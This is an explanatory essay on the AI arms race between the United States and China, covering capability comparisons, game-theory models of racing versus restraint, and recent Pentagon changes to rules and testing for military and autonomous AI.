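# The AI arms race between states, and whether "data for good" norms can restrain governments

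## What the AI arms race is, and what would count as restraint

The AI arms race is the common name for a competition among states, above all the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence and use it in weapons, intelligence work and the surveillance of populations. The name comes from military AI, which is AI used by armed forces for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets and steering weapons. Researchers and officials have used the phrase since at least 2015, some to warn and others to call for more spending, and scholars still disagree about whether it describes what states are doing.

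Governments can use the same data and algorithms to serve people, watch them or help kill them. *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (Bellaby, 2024) describes EMBERS, a forecasting programme that used tweets, news feeds, satellite weather data, flu-search trends and restaurant cancellations to predict changes across whole populations. Programmes of this type look for signs of disease outbreaks, which a health ministry wants to know about, and of political unrest, which an interior ministry wants to know about. The US military runs pattern-finding software on satellite images to identify threats and possible targets.

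A government with these tools has to decide which of these things it will do, knowing that a rival is building the same tools. "Data for good" is the idea that data and algorithms should serve the public interest, together with the norms derived from it. Whether such norms, or any stricter rule, can restrain a government that believes restraint will make it less secure depends a good deal on what the race is for.

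### Three contests under one name

The term "AI arms race" lumps together competition to deploy military AI, to lead in advanced general-purpose models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents), and to control the chips and data that both require. The United States leads in models and chips but has no clear lead in battlefield data or deployed military AI.

The United States leads China in AI models by months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the lead at six to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.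 These estimates are closer than they look, because a lag of a few months can amount to a performance difference of a few per cent. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones, a four-month lag came to 8 points on an index where a leading model of December 2025 scored 152.

Individual models' rankings change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. China's strength may lie more in its number of capable companies. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) compares three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones.

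The American lead in chips is wider. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, that the gap is growing, and that Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no other state can realistically secure every layer of the supply chain, so most governments are choosing whom to depend on. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that Ukraine, the United States and, to a lesser degree, Israel have the best battlefield data, and that China, which last fought a war in 1979, is badly short of it.

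No country leads outright in fielded military AI. Ferguson gives Ukraine the most sophisticated drone forces and China the lead in drone manufacturing and in software for controlling swarms. Ukraine expected to build about ten million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) planned for 300,000 by 2027. But drone counts reflect manufacturing capacity at least as much as AI. In software that helps staff find targets, the United States has shown the largest publicly known operation. Späth reports that its Maven Smart System helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. Chinese systems have little combat record to judge. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are so many possible measures, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can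 support almost any story about who is winning.

Maven also shows why people treat the contests as one. According to Späth, it ran partly on Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, so a commercial product became part of a targeting system. But a country can lead in models and still lack the drones, training data or military organisation to use them.

### An arms race, or ordinary modernisation?

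An arms race is a build-up in which each rival is responding, at least in part, to the other. Armies replace old equipment whether or not they have a rival, so the test is whether a government would have bought the same system at the same speed if the other side had done nothing.

Some scholars identify arms races by looking at military budgets. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, an arms race involves two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

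Scharre found that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and strength, but that military AI does not meet the condition about spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military organisation that learns to use the technology.

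Scharre himself points to a weakness in the budget test: AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and can't be counted the way ships can. Private firms also pay for most of its development. AI could therefore greatly change how an army fights while taking up little of the defence budget. Wallace's threshold provides good evidence that military AI has not set off the kind of spending spiral that preceded the First World War, but much weaker evidence about whether rivals are reacting to each other.

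The strongest evidence of reaction comes from Ukraine. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian makers added onboard cameras and software that can follow a target after the link is lost. Ferguson describes producers working directly with front-line units and revising their products within weeks. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider arms race dynamics already observable and point to a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons.

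The evidence for an arms race between Washington and Beijing consists more of statements. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has declared that in military AI "speed wins". China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named American models when he warned that hostile forces could use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Such remarks are consistent with an arms race but are weak evidence of one, because citing a rival is also a convenient way to argue for policies at home. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes American technology lobbyists who invoked China to argue for a ten-year halt to state-level AI regulation.

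Arbel and Tokson reject the race label. They argue that the AI competition has no finish line, and that because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. These are good arguments against the promise of a lasting victory, but weaker ones against the term "arms race" in the sense of each side reacting to the other, since the nuclear build-up of the Cold War had no finish line either.

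The strategist Colin Gray raised a more sweeping objection. According to War on the Rocks, he looked back on 25 years of research, including his own, and concluded that nobody could usefully separate an arms race from other strategic rivalry. On this view, states do react to each other, but that is seldom the main reason for what they buy.

Others take positions in between. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, describes multiple arms races tied to supply chains and alliances. Research by Stefka Schmid and colleagues, which the research group PEASEC summarises, found a mix of economic, security and status motives, along with opportunities for cooperation that states rarely take.

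Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" to "arms race." In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Robert Jervis set out the idea in a 1978 article. A security dilemma can arise without an aggressor or an abnormal military budget. Charles Glaser, another theorist of the subject, pointed out that making a rival less secure can deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, and a state is sometimes right to arm even when it knows the rival will respond.

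The "arms race" label can itself worsen the dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that when officials treat AI as a race, each round of investment looks aggressive to the other side and so creates the threat it was meant to counter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. This objection to the label largely accepts that each side's fear of the other can drive escalation.

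On the evidence so far, the term "arms race" fits the war in Ukraine well and partly fits American and Chinese military AI. It fits the market for general-purpose models worst, because companies there would compete for customers even if no defence ministry encouraged them.

### What governments use AI for

The uses below differ in what a mistake costs and in who can object to it.

| Use | What the software does | Example | Described by |
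|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Sorts cases and predicts need | Detecting welfare fraud | Holland Michel |
| Policing and surveillance | Identifies and follows people | Matching photographs of strangers to named faces in a database | Bellaby |
| Intelligence | Searches and interprets material too large for analysts to read | Analysing language and speech in intercepted communications | Bellaby |
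| Decision support in war | Ranks, recommends or summarises for a human who formally decides | Maven in the US campaign against Iran; Israel's Gospel and Lavender in Gaza | Späth |
| Autonomous weapons | Selects and attacks targets after activation | Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war | Arbel and Tokson |

Most of the legal and moral argument concerns the boundary between the last two rows. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon has used much the same definition since 2012. It covers a drone that searches an area and chooses a tank to attack, but not one that steers itself towards a tank its pilot has chosen. The two drones can share the same hardware, and an observer on the ground may be unable to tell them apart. Accounts of the war in Ukraine conflict on how much control humans keep. Arbel and Tokson write that both sides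 deploy drones able to identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, while Ukraine, according to Späth, insists that a human confirms every strike.

### From norm to treaty

Rules for these uses vary in how strongly they bind states. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law, and a state that breaks one mostly suffers damage to its reputation. A political commitment is a public promise by a state that creates no legal duty. Examples include the AI principles that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Governments endorsed both documents, but no court can enforce them.

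Domestic law binds a government's own agencies, and a judge may be able to stop them from breaking it. But a later government can undo what an earlier one enacted. Executive orders are especially easy to reverse. Donald Trump, for example, rescinded Joe Biden's order on safety reporting by AI companies as one of his first acts in office.

A treaty legally binds the states that join it, even after a change of government, unless they withdraw. Treaties are also the hardest rules to obtain. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) reports that talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. It attributes the failure partly to states that feared for their own technological progress. A treaty whose members cannot check on one another may also restrain an agency less than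 a statute that courts enforce.

The law of war already governs every attack, including those that use AI, and three of its rules matter most here. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regards them as customary law that binds even states that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
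- **Proportionality.** Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no ratio, so someone has to make a judgement before the strike.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the strike if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm excessive.

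AI puts pressure on the last of these because it can generate far more targets, each of which still needs the same verification. Späth reports that Israel's systems could generate around 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

Restraint means that a government gives up, delays or limits a use of AI because of a norm, a promise, a law or a condition set by someone else, even though it has the means and a security reason to adopt that use. Inability does not count, as when Chinese companies train their models on fewer chips because American export controls keep them from getting more, or when the Pentagon has a modest drone fleet because its procurement is slow. Ordinary prudence does not count either, since armies have their own reasons to reject a weapon that fails in the field.

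Ukraine's policy of human confirmation would count as restraint if Ukraine kept to it even when doing so was a military disadvantage. Confirmation takes time, and an operator cannot approve or veto an attack once jamming cuts the link to the drone. Späth expects that, to survive, Ukraine will soon have to drop the requirement. A drone that breaks off its attack when the link fails would be evidence of restraint, while one that continues to a target it selected itself would be evidence that Ukraine followed the policy only while it was easy to do so.

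## Why rivalry pushes each state to deploy faster

A government may build drones that choose their own targets even if it would prefer that nobody had them, because the value of holding back depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on someone else's decision, helps identify when this happens.

Suppose two hostile states can each field such a drone, and each must choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. If only one races, it gains a military edge, which it values at 5, while the other faces a better-armed enemy and gets 0. If both restrain themselves, they keep the existing balance and save the money, which is worth 3 to each. If both race, the balance is also unchanged, but each has paid for the drones and suffers the accidents, so each gets 1.

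The race between two states can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing earns it 5 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. As in a security dilemma, this can happen even if neither state is an aggressor.

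### What each game asks of diplomats

An outcome in the table is stable if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on the order of the four payoffs. A government may well order them differently, and changing a single number produces a different game.

| Game | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
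| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 | One races and the other restrains |

In a prisoner's dilemma a promise achieves little, since each state would break it even if it knew the other would keep it. Diplomats therefore have to change the payoffs. A penalty worth more than 2 on any state that races would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. No world government exists to impose such a penalty, so the rival usually has to impose it later, which requires repeated dealings and some way of detecting cheating.

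The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here a government values racing alone at only 2, perhaps because it fears that the new weapon will start a war by accident. It prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. Two states that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because they don't trust each other. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If holding back alone meant losing a war, and so was worth −6 instead of 0, the government would need to be more than 87.5% sure. Inspections can help by raising that confidence, and defences can help by limiting the harm if the rival races anyway.

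In a game of chicken, both sides racing is the worst outcome, even worse than falling behind. Each state wants to race, but only if the other will back down. This rewards the state that first makes a convincing commitment to race, for instance by handing a decision to a machine that nobody can call off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions a precedent, the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating nuclear launch decisions. Hotlines and agreed ways to back down matter most in this game. A treaty of mutual restraint would still be fragile, because each side would gain from breaking it while the other complied.

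The same AI risk can fit more than one of the standard games from game theory. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six of these games, and each risk fitted about three on average. They told the model to include every plausible match, which raised the average. They also wrote a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must choose between limiting an autonomous strike drone programme and accelerating it. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits, although both models had the same description of what each outcome was worth.

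### How much danger would make restraint rational?

Most recent formal work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better. Both are more extreme cases than a drone, but the same calculation applies to all three.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents shared dangers such as an uncontrollable system or a great-power war.

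Accelerating while the other country doesn't is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2 before subtracting c. If c, the loss from the shared danger, is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, they are in a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a contest between the United States and China can create conditions for cooperation.

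The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* expresses the same turning point as a probability. If a disaster would be as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How much a country dreads losing doesn't affect the threshold, because that dread matters only when the rival might build the system. The threshold concerns whether a state would break an agreement that its rival is keeping.

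Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

This argument holds only if both governments believe in the danger. If only one does, it faces stag-hunt payoffs while the other faces prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. The other will race regardless, and the first, knowing this, does better to race as well. Abraham and colleagues therefore make a shared assessment of the risk the condition for cooperation.

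The incentive to race also depends on who bears the damage from a disaster. In Abraham and colleagues' game, disaster hits both countries, so a country that slows down alone gets no protection, and racing is always the best reply to a rival that races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which disaster wipes out the gains of the player who took the risk. Among players who commit in advance to being always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only stable outcome while the maximum risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, either joint safe play or joint unsafe play can be stable. Above 92%, safe play does better even against an unsafe rival.

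An AI-controlled drone that hits its owner's troops mainly hurts its owner, who has strong reason to fix it. A system that misreads an exercise as an attack endangers both sides. But when faulty targeting kills civilians in enemy territory, neither government need suffer much unless voters, allies or courts punish the one responsible. That government may then ignore those deaths when deciding whether to deploy the system, and rivalry alone gives it no reason to consider them.

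### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of this pressure, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which everyone values at 0.

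A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the safety level times e, the enmity between teams. But the team also adds the same small amount of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n for n teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases, and rises with μ because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill largely decides the race.

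The formulas for the three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger because teams learn when they need to gamble. With two teams and full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.75 if neither knows its own strength or its rival's. Once each team learns its own strength, only the strongest possible team is that careful, and weaker teams choose lower safety levels to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

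The result suggests that repeated reports about how close a rival has come may push a government to take more risks, even if every report is accurate. This is not a case against inspections, because the teams learn about each other's capabilities but never sign an agreement that inspections could check. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

Other work supports the finding about the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as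 fast as possible at an expected loss. This can be rational because a firm that holds back still bears the risk from a rival's system but gets none of the prize.

### Does self-interest lead to a race or a pause?

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about states, largely because they start from different ideas of what a state wants.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a number that measures rivalry, and that safety work slows the growth of capability. Under these assumptions, each country cuts safety work to the lowest workable level. They justify the first assumption by saying that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is a later one.

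The conclusion follows almost directly from that formula. The formula leaves out the harm a disaster would do, so safety appears only as something that slows a country down. The rivalry term doesn't affect a country's own choice, since a country that valued only its own capability would cut safety just as far. The argument, presented as a sketch, describes well what a government would do if it ignored the danger, but it doesn't show that competition makes governments ignore the danger.

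*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the risk of catastrophe and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. Each of two states chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and both states lose C if control of the technology is lost. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none.

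The formulas give three ranges for C when the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and capability largely decides who wins. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, there can be a fourth situation in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance. This fits the experiment described above, in which falling behind drove unsafe development.

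This result relies on convenient assumptions. If both states pause, one of them still wins the prize safely, so the comparison is between risky development and slower, perfectly safe development. It would be harder to persuade states to accept a lasting ban. The threshold also depends on the 15% risk from racing. If that risk were 5%, C would have to reach about 2.9 before a mutual pause between equals became stable.

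Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The group cites opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Biden's order on safety reporting. Trump rescinded that order, which shows how quickly a government's view of the risk can change.

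*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more mixed answer for two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. A greater hazard, faster progress in safety research and more patience all favour slowing down together. But the firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

### How long does a lead last?

In all these models, the state that comes first wins a prize. For superintelligence, the prize might be the power to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* sets out several doubts about this prize. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics point out that spies can steal the technology behind a lead, and that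 an invention must still go through procurement and production before soldiers can use it.

The best evidence for a lasting lead comes from simulations. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two economies, one with a head start in AGI of between three months and two years. The gap tended to close in the roughly 20% of runs where the system was stable. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. About 96% of those runs involved AI that speeds up its own improvement.

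Those percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so more than 60% of the runs included self-improvement. He also assumed that AGI is controllable, and he doesn't claim that economic dominance brings military dominance. But the simulations do show that the argument depends on self-improvement. Even after the leader had become five times richer, a forceful response prevented the extreme gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% with it. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon therefore has a serious reason to fear falling behind, and coding agents already do much of the engineering work.

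Designs for drones and targeting software change within weeks, but even a brief lead may save a town. The pressure to race also depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Kempkey and colleagues note that massed armoured attacks in Ukraine now suffer ruinous losses because of cheap drones and constant surveillance. If AI mostly helps defenders, a state that races alone gains less power to conquer and one that holds back alone faces less danger, so the prisoner's dilemma is weaker.

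### Does safety cost speed?

In the models, safety work also slows deployment, which is only partly true of weapons. An army wants a drone that works in rain and under jamming, and testing for that is part of building it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems. An army that skips security testing to save three months may let an enemy blind or misdirect its weapons.

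Other precautions do slow attacks down, including human confirmation of each strike. Checking whether a building shelters families may delay an attack without making it more effective. A commander under pressure will tend to keep the tests that make a weapon hit its target and drop the ones that mainly protect other people. States in a rivalry can therefore still engineer their weapons very carefully, and a government that calls its system "safe" may mean only that it reliably hits its target.

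### Who is racing?

The games treat each state as a single actor with one set of payoffs, which Roussel and colleagues list among their simplifications. An American president faces an election every four years, and the party in power may prefer a short-term gain to a policy that would serve the country over decades. If patience favours restraint, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds for firms, electoral politics makes restraint less likely.

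Companies also have their own incentives. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) suggests that the idea of a zero-sum race between nations may persist partly because the leading American and Chinese companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share. A company can gain from a race that leaves its country no safer. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' pace, so their model can't capture cases where companies influence governments.

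### "We must beat China"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines what happens when this reasoning enters politics. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US vice-president JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said in the same speech that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. OpenAI, in its advice to the US government that year, described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

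Abiri argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if a lead will last, if regulation slows innovation, and if the extra speed makes the country safer. He disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and sometimes more innovation. Deregulation also removes protection against cyberattacks, disinformation and, later on, AI-assisted biological weapons. When each country deregulates because of the other, both become more vulnerable.

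The last of these points is Abiri's strongest, since a country can suffer from its own unregulated technology whatever its rival does. The evidence on regulation is less direct, because limits on car exhausts may have little bearing on tests for an AI model. Abiri takes the shrinking gap as proof that speed brings no lasting advantage, but in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly equal.

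The China argument may be true even though companies and politicians benefit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful version in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. He argues that any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because either side could break out of an agreement too easily. If he is right about the permanent lead, past cases in which rivals caught up give little reason to expect the same with AGI, and a country that paused alone would be taking an enormous risk.

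That is a good argument against a moratorium that only one side observes, and perhaps against long testing periods before the most advanced models are released, but it is a poor argument against regulation in general. A rule that makes companies guard their models against theft would protect an American lead, and a rule about software that detects welfare fraud would barely affect it. Someone who opposes a particular rule because the United States must beat China ought to be able to say roughly how many months the rule would set the United States back, and what China could do in that time.

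## How competition changes military rules and budgets

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to move quickly on AI. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), he told commanders and agency heads that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment or say how imperfect a system could be and still be used.

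A ranking of risks affects a weapon only through the offices that must fund, test and approve it. Getting from a general's worry about a rival to the delivery of a drone to a soldier takes roughly seven steps, and a government can save time at each one by shortening a check.

| Step | The usual check | How the Pentagon is saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Analysts estimate what a rival can do, and how soon | The strategy assumes a race for the foreseeable future |
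| Strategy | Officials weigh speed against safety and cost | Slowness counts as the greater risk |
| Money | Congress funds particular programmes | A flexible reserve pays for urgent AI projects |
| Contract | The supplier and the Pentagon negotiate limits on use | Suppliers must accept "any lawful use" |
| Testing | Independent testers try the system in realistic conditions | The independent test office is shrinking |
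| Approval | Senior officials review autonomous weapons | A monthly board can waive rules that aren't in statute |
| Use | Staff verify targets and study harm to civilians | AI agents help from campaign planning to the strike |

Hegseth's choice of measures creates much of the pressure. Project leaders must report monthly on how quickly they deploy new systems, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. An office that refuses to share data has seven days to justify the refusal. A military exercise without meaningful use of AI risks a budget review. The public strategy does not require a monthly count of accidents or misidentified targets, so an official who deploys a flawed system on time can do well on most of its measures until the flaw shows up in the field.

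The new Barrier Removal Board can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, which matters because few American limits on military AI are set by statute. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its policy on autonomous weapons both seem to be non-statutory.

### The rules the Pentagon made for itself

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They required staff to use judgement and remain responsible for AI (responsible), reduce unintended bias (equitable), understand how the systems work and be able to audit them (traceable), test them for defined uses (reliable), and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (governable). In January 2026, Hegseth did not revoke these principles, but under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy,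 so it is unclear how much of the older text still applies.

Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, is a more specific rule. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A group of senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A working group advises on which weapons need this review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), its members include lawyers, the AI office and the independent test office.

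The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. An operator who sets the search area, type of target and time limit before launch may have exercised enough judgement to comply. The directive exempts several kinds of system from the senior review, including human-supervised defences that shoot down incoming weapons. Breaking Defense pointed out that the deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

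It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped or delayed a weapon. Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had needed to go through it, which meant either that no proposal had met the conditions for review or that officials had waived it each time. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about the revised process that brought little clarity. If no weapon reached the review in its first decade, the review itself can't have slowed American autonomous weapons, although the prospect of it may have deterred some developers.

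On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Trump also ordered annual reviews from then on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never been on a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give opponents of any safeguard a yearly chance to remove it.

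The deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would stop autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether 90 days was enough time to study the danger. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, to make a host country close its bases or airspace to American forces. His objection is military and doesn't depend on any view about the morality of autonomous weapons.

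Not everyone who wants to change the directive wants to weaken it. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could bring targeting software under a review that now focuses on the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update of the definitions.

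Congress could take some of these rules out of the Pentagon's hands. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would:

- write the directive's review process into statute, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it
- require a way for operators to step in or end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
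- set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI, and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. The committee evidently thinks the military can speed up and still keep a record of its mistakes.

### Fewer people to find the faults

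The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and it doesn't answer to the people who run the weapons programmes. Hegseth roughly halved its staff in May 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft, however, would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons hold up against "adaptive adversaries".

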